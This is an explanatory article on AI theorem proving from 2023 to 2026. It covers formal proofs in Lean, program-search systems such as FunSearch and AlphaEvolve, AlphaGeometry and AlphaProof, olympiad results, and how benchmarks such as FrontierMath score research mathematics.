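# AI theorem proving and automated mathematical research since 2023: results, forecasts and the response of mathematicians

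## What a proof is, how a computer checks one, and what happened between 2023 and 2026

AI theorem proving is the use of artificial intelligence to find proofs of mathematical statements and, increasingly, to write those proofs in a form that a computer can check. Computers have helped with proofs since the 1970s, mostly by carrying out calculations that people had planned. Between 2023 and 2026 AI systems progressed from solving school competition problems to answering questions that had been open for decades. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it that month. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code, with no readable paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification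 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although nobody had yet read the whole argument.

### Conjectures, theorems and proofs

A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as probably true but nobody has proved. A proof is an argument that starts from definitions and established statements and reaches the new statement by steps that each follow logically from earlier ones. Once a conjecture has a proof, mathematicians call it a theorem. The established statements ultimately rest on a few axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof.

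Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is some whole number added to itself. So if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* = *s* + *s* and *b* = *t* + *t* for some whole numbers *s* and *t*. Adding the two gives *a* + *b* = (*s* + *t*) + (*s* + *t*), which is a whole number added to itself and therefore even. The argument covers every pair of even numbers, which trying examples could not do.

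A general claim can hold in the first few cases and still be false. Pierre de Fermat conjectured in the seventeenth century that numbers of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 are always prime. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler found that the next, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417. A single case that shows a general claim to be false is called a counterexample, and it settles the question as firmly as a proof. Some of the best-known AI results are counterexamples. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs can grow as *n* increases. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements of points that break the limit.

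Mathematicians want understanding from a proof as well as certainty. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston describes people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes, then discover that they wanted understanding and had no use for the list. He interprets the controversy over the four-colour theorem in the same way. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computation too long for anyone to follow by hand. In Thurston's view, few people doubted the result, but many were unhappy that the computation did not show them why four colours suffice.

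*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) argues that if a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made Andrew Wiles's proof, completed a few years later, important. This slightly understates the value of opaque proofs, since people can build on a theorem they know to be true even if nobody understands why it holds.

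### Preprints and peer review

Mathematicians usually make a new proof public as a preprint, a paper that its authors post online before a journal accepts it. Most mathematics preprints go to arXiv, a free online archive that opened in 1991. The authors then send the paper to a journal for peer review, in which the editor asks one or more specialists, called referees, for an opinion. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician and former journal editor quoted in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), distinguishes two questions that journals consider about a paper: whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting.

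Referees check correctness less thoroughly than outsiders tend to assume. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) collects the evidence. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in a journal of the American Mathematical Society that many, and probably most, papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Editors of leading journals told the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen that they first seek quick opinions on a paper's importance, and that the slower check for errors never guarantees correctness. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist with no post in mathematics, and nobody has refereed the paper, but its history draws on the work of specialists. It also includes cases in which mathematicians' acceptance of a proof did not depend on publication. Grigori Perelman never sent his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, and mathematicians accepted it after several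 teams had worked through the details. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture passed review and appeared in print in 2021, but most of the field still does not accept it.

Sometimes referees cannot finish checking a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of the computation. By then Hales had started a project to have a computer check the whole argument, including the text, which was completed in 2014.

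### A proof that a computer can check

Hales needed a proof assistant, which is software in which a person or an AI writes a proof as code and a computer checks every step. A proof in this form is called a formal proof, and turning an ordinary proof into one is called formalisation. Proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Mizar. Most AI-generated formal proofs are written in Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013.

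The theorem about even numbers makes a good first example, and ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute in Berlin, uses it in a beginners' tutorial. In Lean it can look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Everything from `theorem` to `Even (a + b)` is the statement. It introduces two whole numbers, `a` and `b` (ℤ stands for the whole numbers, including negative ones). The assumptions are that `a` is even, labelled `ha`, and that `b` is even, labelled `hb`. The claim that `a + b` is even comes after the last colon.

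The proof follows the word `by` and takes the same steps as the proof in words, but leaves no gaps for the reader to fill. The first `obtain` line uses the assumption that `a` is even, which means that some number added to itself gives `a`. The line names that number `s` and records the equation `a = s + s` under the label `hs`. The next line does the same for `b`, with `t`. The proof now needs a number that, added to itself, gives `a + b`, and `use s + t` supplies one. The `rw` line (for "rewrite") replaces `a` and `b` by their sums, which leaves the equation (*s* + *s*) + (*t* + *t*) = (*s* + *t*) + (*s* + *t*). The last command, `ring`, proves this equation by routine algebra.

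Commands such as `obtain` and `ring` are called tactics. They are small programs, which can have bugs, so Lean checks their output separately. Tactics build a proof term, which spells out the complete argument. Here the core of the term consists of the number `s + t` and a proof that doubling it gives `a + b`. A separate program, the kernel, then checks that the term proves the statement. According to the lecture notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, the tactics and other machinery run to tens of thousands of lines, but errors in them are harmless because the kernel rejects any faulty term. *The Lean Language Reference*, the manual from Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes the kernel as minimal because it only checks proof terms. This design makes Lean so useful for AI because a language model can produce a thousand wrong proofs and one right one, and the kernel will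 identify the right one without anyone reading the others.

The word `Even` in the example comes from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that the first line loads, rather than from Lean itself. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions in it, from 770 contributors, with 28 maintainers who decide what goes in. A new proof rarely has to start from nothing, because it can cite Mathlib's theorems by name, such as the one stating that there are infinitely many primes.

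The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement as typed. If the author of the example had typed `Even (a + a)` by mistake, the kernel would have accepted a proof of that statement too, though it was not the intended one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, which a person has to judge. Programmers can also write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not written yet. Lean accepts the file with a warning, and a separate command lists every axiom a theorem rests on, which reveals any unfinished step. For a finished proof, the list should contain at most three axioms, all standard parts of Lean's logic.

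Formal proofs remained rare for a long time because they are far longer than written ones. In 1994 Thurston expected such programs to become part of the mathematician's working environment "in not too many years", but judged formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being. AI systems have since taken on much of the work through autoformalisation, the translation of a written statement or proof into a formal one.

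### Models and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to work through a problem at length before answering. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It can search the literature, run a calculation or submit a proof to Lean, and it uses each result in its next attempt. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are commonly called labs, and they often use models they have not released.

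Aarhus University distinguishes two kinds of AI system for research mathematics. Formal systems write proofs in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks them. Informal systems write ordinary mathematical prose, which human experts have to check. The strongest systems of both kinds are agents that run on general-purpose language models.

### Where the problems come from

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for school students. According to the IMO, more than 600 contestants from over 100 countries attempt six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day and no calculators. Every answer must be a complete proof. Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42, and about half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The IMO is a convenient test for AI systems because the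 problems are hard, new every year and all marked on the same scale. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that it is a limited guide to research because the people who set the problems already know the answers.

The Erdős problems are a step closer to research. Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize of between $10 and several thousand dollars. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website, at first for private use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counted 565 solved and 652 open problems there at the start of August 2026. They range from minor puzzles to famous questions, and most belong to number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement) and graph theory (the study of networks), the fields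 where language models have done best. Labs soon saw that they could use the site as a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing systems. However, a problem listed as open may already have been solved. At Christmas 2025 two young enthusiasts posted an AI proof for Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

The Millennium Prize Problems are at the far end of the scale. On 24 May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous questions, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* recounts. Where they stood in late November 2026 can be gathered from MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*:

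| Problem | The question, roughly | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a closed three-dimensional space can shrink to a point, is the space a three-dimensional sphere? | Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which is tied to the spread of the primes, have real part 1/2? | Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026 |
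| Navier–Stokes equations | Can the smooth flow of a fluid in three dimensions break down? | OpenAI released a solution in September 2026; the institute calls the question "apparently" settled |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Does a rigorous quantum theory of a certain type exist, and do its particles have a minimum mass above zero? | OpenAI announced a construction of the theory in October 2026; the mass gap is open |
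| P versus NP | If a computer can check a solution quickly, can it also find one quickly? | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does a function attached to certain cubic equations predict how plentiful their solutions in fractions are? | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | In shapes that polynomial equations define, do certain abstract features always come from smaller shapes of the same sort? | Open |

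The institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. It has awarded the prize once, in 2010, to Perelman, who turned it down.

The International Mathematical Union, whose members are countries, awards the Fields Medal, the best-known honour in mathematics, and holds the International Congress of Mathematicians every four years. At the July 2026 congress, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, spoke about "the age of AI". Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* found little consensus among mathematicians about what should follow.

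### Chronology

- 14 December 2023: Google DeepMind published FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs that search for mathematical constructions.
- July 2024: Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the IMO with proofs in Lean, as the history kept by the Lean FRO records.
- July 2025: Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six IMO problems, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted was enough for gold.
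- 4 January 2026: Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution to Erdős Problem 728 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.
- 11 February 2026: Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, reported that a Google DeepMind model was solving professional research problems.
- May 2026: Google DeepMind announced that its agent AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine open Erdős problems.
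- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI announced ten results from an unreleased model named Astra.
- By mid-August 2026: Thousands of mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration on the use of AI in their field.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).
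- September 2026: Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.
- September 2026: The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) published recommendations for labs.
- October 2026: OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.
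- 20 November 2026: Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
- 21 November 2026: The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that proof.
- 25 November 2026: A version of it about 150 times shorter appeared.

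## How AI systems find proofs

A language model asked for a proof will nearly always produce something that looks like one. The successful systems therefore combine a model that generates candidates with a filter that rejects bad ones, such as a scoring program, a geometry engine or Lean. The filter determines which problems a system can attempt and how far people can trust its output. The systems below appeared between December 2023 and 2026. Most of their scores are now out of date, but their ideas are still in use.

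### Program search: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Some problems ask for an object and come with a number that measures how good it is. The cap set problem, for example, asks for as many points as possible whose *n* coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, such that no three of the points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. When *n* = 2, a cap set cannot contain all of (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2), because their sum is (0,3). The largest cap set there has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to *n* = 6, where it is 112.

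For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 points and far too many combinations to try. In December 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind reported a cap set of 512 points there, larger than any known before. Their system, FunSearch, did not search for the set directly. As Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, explain, it searched for a short Python program that builds one. The researchers wrote a fixed skeleton that starts with an empty set and adds points in order of priority, skipping any point that would break the rule. FunSearch had to find only the function that gives each point its priority. It repeated four steps:

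1. Propose. FunSearch picks two earlier programs, favouring short ones with high scores, and a language model writes a new version.
2. Run. A computer builds a cap set with the new program, and discards the program if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
3. Score. The score is the number of points in the set.
4. Keep. The program goes into a database with several separate populations. From time to time FunSearch deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a good program in one of the survivors, so that the search does not get stuck on variants of one mediocre idea.

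The first program gave every point the same priority. The language model, Codey, had no special training on the problem, and the researchers drew about a million samples from it. They typically ran 15 copies of the model and used 150 ordinary processors for scoring.

A program is also easier to learn from than a list of 512 points. The team used the same approach to study how fast the largest cap set grows as *n* increases. The growth rate is the limit of *c*ₙ^(1/*n*), where *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set, and mathematicians had shown that it is between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the best program and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They used this symmetry to raise the bound further.

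Mathematicians who tried FunSearch on their own problems found that it has limits. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) applies FunSearch to a question about permutations and notes that the programs evolved for one size of a problem tend to fail on other sizes.

The cap set problem has also become a poor test of newer models. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) points out that any model trained after December 2023 may have had the record-breaking program in its training data.

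Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, runs the same loop on much larger pieces of code. FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the newer system edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and can spend hours testing a single candidate. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

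Its best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that computers multiply constantly. The school method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Since a 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1. The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because one can apply the method to blocks within blocks. The work for *n*×*n* matrices grows like *n* to the power log₄48, about 2.792, instead of log₄49, about 2.807.

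AlphaEvolve rewrote a standard program that searches for such methods by gradually adjusting numbers to reduce an error. The scoring step rounded each number to the nearest whole or half number, so that a successful method was exactly right rather than just very close.

Novikov and colleagues call the result the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. Earlier methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they do not work when the matrix entries are themselves matrices. For arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, another AI system had found a method with 47. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, also point to an earlier announcement of a similar result and convert AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only ordinary fractions.

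The white paper reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues tested it on 67 problems and described the failures as well. Setting up a problem usually took them a few hours at most. They mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for constructions, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to a language model could then start a fast search through millions of candidates. On one fairly simple problem, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, but on a harder problem it could not find the most elaborate constructions. AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements in the score led towards a good answer,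 and sometimes struggled when they did not.

Program search can show that a good object exists but usually can't prove that no better one does. For example, finding a 512-point cap set doesn't show that a 513-point one is impossible. When the output is a number, researchers also have to rule out rounding errors. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* used AlphaEvolve to lower the best known upper bound on how fast the work of multiplying very large matrices must grow with their size. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one graphics chip. The researchers then converted the best solution to fractions and recalculated the bound with exact arithmetic.

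### A language model with a geometry engine: AlphaGeometry

School geometry poses a particular difficulty because a proof may need a point that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose a triangle *ABC* has *AB* = *AC*, and the task is to prove that its angles at *B* and *C* are equal. A symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of deduction, can get stuck here. Adding the midpoint *D* of *BC* creates two triangles, *ABD* and *ACD*, with matching sides, so the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. The engine cannot invent such points, called auxiliary points, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

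In AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, a language model suggests them. Very few geometry proofs existed in a form a computer could use, so Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, made their own:

1. They generated nearly a billion random geometric figures.
2. The engine deduced everything it could about each figure.
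3. For each conclusion, a program traced back which facts the proof needed. If the proof used points that the conclusion did not involve, those points counted as auxiliary constructions.
4. After removing duplicates, the team had about 100 million theorems with proofs, and trained a language model on them from scratch. They then trained it further on the roughly nine million proofs that contained auxiliary points.

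To solve a problem, the engine first deduces what it can. If it does not reach the goal, the model suggests a point to add to the figure, and the engine tries again. These steps repeat until the system finds a proof or reaches a limit.

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO problems set since 2000. The test excluded about a quarter of the IMO's geometry problems, not counting combinatorial ones, because the system's specialised language could not express them. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30, close to the average gold medallist's result, while the best earlier program solved 10. The engine alone solved 14, and it solved 18 with human-written rules for adding points. GPT-4, a general language model of the time, solved none by itself, and the engine solved only 15 when GPT-4 suggested the points.

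The specially trained model may not have been essential, though these comparisons suggest it was. The later paper *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) described a program that reached a gold-medal level without a language model. The program uses hand-written rules to choose which points to add to a diagram, favoring points where several lines or circles meet, midpoints, reflections and the feet of perpendiculars. The 18-problem comparison used only rigid templates, so it probably understated how well hand-written rules can work.

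AlphaGeometry 2 could describe more kinds of problem than the original, including ones about the path of a moving point, and had a faster engine, according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026). TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that it solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the original. Both versions work only on geometry.

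### Learning inside Lean: AlphaProof

AlphaProof finds proofs in Lean using the method of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. The method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a score for each attempt. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes proving a theorem as a kind of single-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a Lean tactic, and each move loses one point, so shorter proofs score better. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a search program uses both to decide which sequences of moves to explore. When a tactic splits a proof into several parts, all of them have to be proved, so the search focuses on the part that looks hardest.

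The training had four stages:

1. The network learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics.
2. It learned to imitate people's tactics from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib.
3. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in several ways, which gave about 80 million formal statements.
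4. The network tried to prove or disprove these statements, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. The program allotted more computing to problems that it sometimes failed and set aside those it always solved.

The translations did not have to be accurate to be useful in training, because even a wrong translation gives the system a definite statement to practice proving or disproving. On a test of 50 IMO problems, the translator got 60% right on its first try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. Such errors matter much more when someone wants an answer to a particular question.

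The translation stage took about 100,000 TPU-days and the main training about 80,000. A TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most university groups.

For the hardest problems AlphaProof continues to learn after it has seen the question. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and the system produces hundreds of thousands of them. The network then trains on the variants along with the original. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to solve a related problem first. The table shows what more computing bought on 258 past IMO problems, none of them in geometry:

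| Computing per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 58.3% |

Even with the most computing, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

AlphaProof's public test was the 2024 IMO. Google DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed the settings before the organisers released the problems. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand, although their attempts at one of the combinatorics problems failed on the first day. Some questions asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example to find all functions with a certain property. For those, Gemini generated 500 guesses, and AlphaProof eliminated wrong ones by disproving them. On Problem 1 it eliminated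 99% of them, each within ten minutes, but on Problem 6 it eliminated only 7%.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. It trained for two to three days on each problem, while contestants get nine hours for the whole exam. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers marked the proofs by the official rules and gave every solved problem full marks. The total was 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. This was much better than the results of earlier systems, which typically solved only a few of the easiest IMO problems (Google DeepMind, 2024).

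### Reasoning models that write ordinary proofs

At the 2025 IMO, a year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote proofs in English within the 4.5-hour limit, without translation into Lean or days of computing. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points. They say the model explored several possible solutions at the same time and combined them, and that it had extra reinforcement learning on proofs and other multi-step reasoning, access to a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general tips for the IMO in its instructions.

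An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35 points. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to giving the model more computing power while it works on a problem (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The model had no internet access or other tools. The commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* found the use of general-purpose methods the most impressive part, because they might carry over to work outside competitions.

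IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as students' answers, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said graders found most of the proofs "easy to follow". The IMO confirmed that the proofs were complete and correct, but did not examine the model or how the company ran it. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its proofs independently, and they all agreed on the scores. According to TechRepublic, Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, objected that nobody had marked OpenAI's work under the official guidelines.

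This objection is reasonable, since Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* gives 35 as the minimum for gold, and one point fewer would have meant silver. But OpenAI posted its proofs online, so anyone could check them. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher than the two models. Forecasters had been betting on this milestone for years.

People have to check a model's natural-language proofs themselves, but the model can attempt any question that someone can write down, including the many that are hard to state in Lean.

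### Teams of agents

The 2026 systems combine these methods. Georgiev and colleagues described an early version in November 2025. It addressed a question about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a number system with finitely many elements. AlphaEvolve found a general way to build small Kakeya sets. Deep Think proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. People passed each system's output to the next.

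In a team of agents, copies of a model do much of that connecting themselves. Lean is useful here because it can check a plan before anyone has carried it out. Suppose that the task is to prove that the sum of three even numbers is even. One agent might write this outline:

```
import Mathlib

lemma two_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry

theorem three_evens (a b c : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b)
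    (hc : Even c) : Even (a + b + c) := by
  exact two_evens (a + b) c (two_evens a b ha hb) hc
```

The first statement is a lemma, an intermediate result, and `sorry` marks its missing proof. The second is the theorem, whose proof uses the lemma twice. Lean accepts the outline, which confirms that the theorem follows if the lemma is true. A second agent can now work on the lemma without knowing the theorem. If Lean rejects an attempt, the error message shows where it failed, and the agent tries again. If the lemma turns out to be false, the first agent needs a new plan. A real project may have thousands of lemmas, many of which agents split again, and the agents can work in parallel for days. AlphaProof's search already did something similar within a single proof, by putting a placeholder in every part except the one it was working on.

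When there is no formal statement, another agent can check a written proof for mistakes, as a referee would. This is useful but less reliable than checking in Lean, because the agent may be a copy of the model that wrote the proof and may miss the same errors.

Running many attempts at once mainly saves time. In Georgiev and colleagues' tests, AlphaEvolve beat a published record much sooner with 20 parallel processes than with two, but used more computation in total. They also found that a mixture of strong and cheap models sometimes did better than strong models alone, perhaps because the cheap ones produced more varied ideas.

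Labs disclose different amounts about such runs. The AlphaProof paper gives the size of the network, the computing used in each stage and the success rate on whole sets of problems. The announcement of the 2025 Gemini result gives none of these. When OpenAI announced its Astra results in August 2026, the model was unreleased, so outsiders could not repeat the work. For most of the results OpenAI released in October 2026, the known detail is that they came from a single prompt. That describes how much a person contributed but not the size of the run, because one prompt can start a short answer or a long run with many agents. Readers can check a formal proof without knowing how a lab found it, but they cannot tell from the proof how many attempts failed or what the search cost.

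### What each method needs and what it returns

| Method | What someone has to supply | What rejects bad attempts | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program search (FunSearch, AlphaEvolve) | A program that scores any candidate | The scoring program | An object, with code that builds or finds it |
| Language model with a geometry engine (AlphaGeometry) | A problem in a geometry language | The engine's rules | A geometric proof that people can read |
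| Reinforcement learning in Lean (AlphaProof) | A statement in Lean | Lean | A formal proof or disproof |
| Reasoning model (Deep Think, OpenAI's 2025 model) | The question in ordinary words | The model's own checks, then human readers | A written proof |
| Team of agents with Lean | The question, and a formal statement that someone has checked | Lean for the formal parts, other agents for the rest | A formal proof, a written one or both |

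The less work a method takes to set up, the more work it takes to check the result. With program search, the user has to write a good scoring program but can then check the winning object easily. Putting a question to a reasoning model takes no preparation, but the user has to read the whole proof.

With Lean, the main risk is that the formal statement is wrong. When Hubert and colleagues prepared their tests, they found public benchmark problems that people had translated incorrectly into Lean. Some were false as stated, and others had contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a system can produce a valid formal proof of such a problem without solving the intended one.

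## Measuring how much research mathematics a system can do

The claim that an AI system can do research mathematics means little without details. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao writes it as a template in which some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of correctness. Public tests differ in how they fill in these details.

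### FrontierMath: marking final answers

The research institute Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in late 2024. More than 70 mathematicians worked on it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Epoch AI describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The benchmark originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch published 12 of the 350 as samples and kept the rest private so that they would not appear in models' training data.

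Each problem has a single final answer, either a whole number or a formula, and a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. This makes marking quick, but the program does not check the reasoning. For example, a problem might ask how many regions a disc is divided into when every pair of five points on its edge is joined by a straight line, with no three lines meeting at one point inside. A model that tries one, two, three and four points finds 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, guesses that the number always doubles, and answers 16. This answer earns full marks, but the doubling rule is wrong, because six points give 31 regions instead of 32. Epoch tries to choose answers that are hard to guess, which makes lucky guesses rarer, but a model can still reach a correct answer through a step it has not proved.

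The scores rose quickly:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Best models at launch | Under 2% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 only | 13% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician, Tier 4 only | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, corrected Tier 4 only | 88% |
| September 2026 | Best models | 94% |

The 2024 figure comes from Epoch AI, and the September 2025 figure comes from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). The 94% comes from the writer Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

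These numbers depend on how many tries a system gets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight across both. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled every run of every model it had in October 2025 and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, although no model then scored much above 25% in a single run. Scores also depend on computing power. Epoch staff tested Google's system blind and entered the problems themselves, but *AI co-mathematician* (2026) notes that the system ran with no limit on the number of calls to a model.

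Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems. Epoch released a corrected set of 338 problems on 12 June 2026. Scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed much the same. Part of the jump from 48% in May to 88% in June may therefore come from the corrections.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became controversial when people learned that the company also had access to nearly all of the problems and solutions. Critics doubted the high score of its o3 model. Epoch had held back only 50 problems for independent testing. *Thinking Machines* recounts that OpenAI and Epoch then issued clarifications and said that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, and Epoch withholds the other 20.

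The held-back problems provide a check that does not require trusting anybody, because a model trained on the shared problems should do much better on those than on the rest. The check is coarse, since only 20 problems are held back and each is worth five percentage points. The later scores are more reassuring. Only OpenAI has access to the shared problems, yet Google's system and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 48% and 88%.

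### First Proof: marking whole proofs

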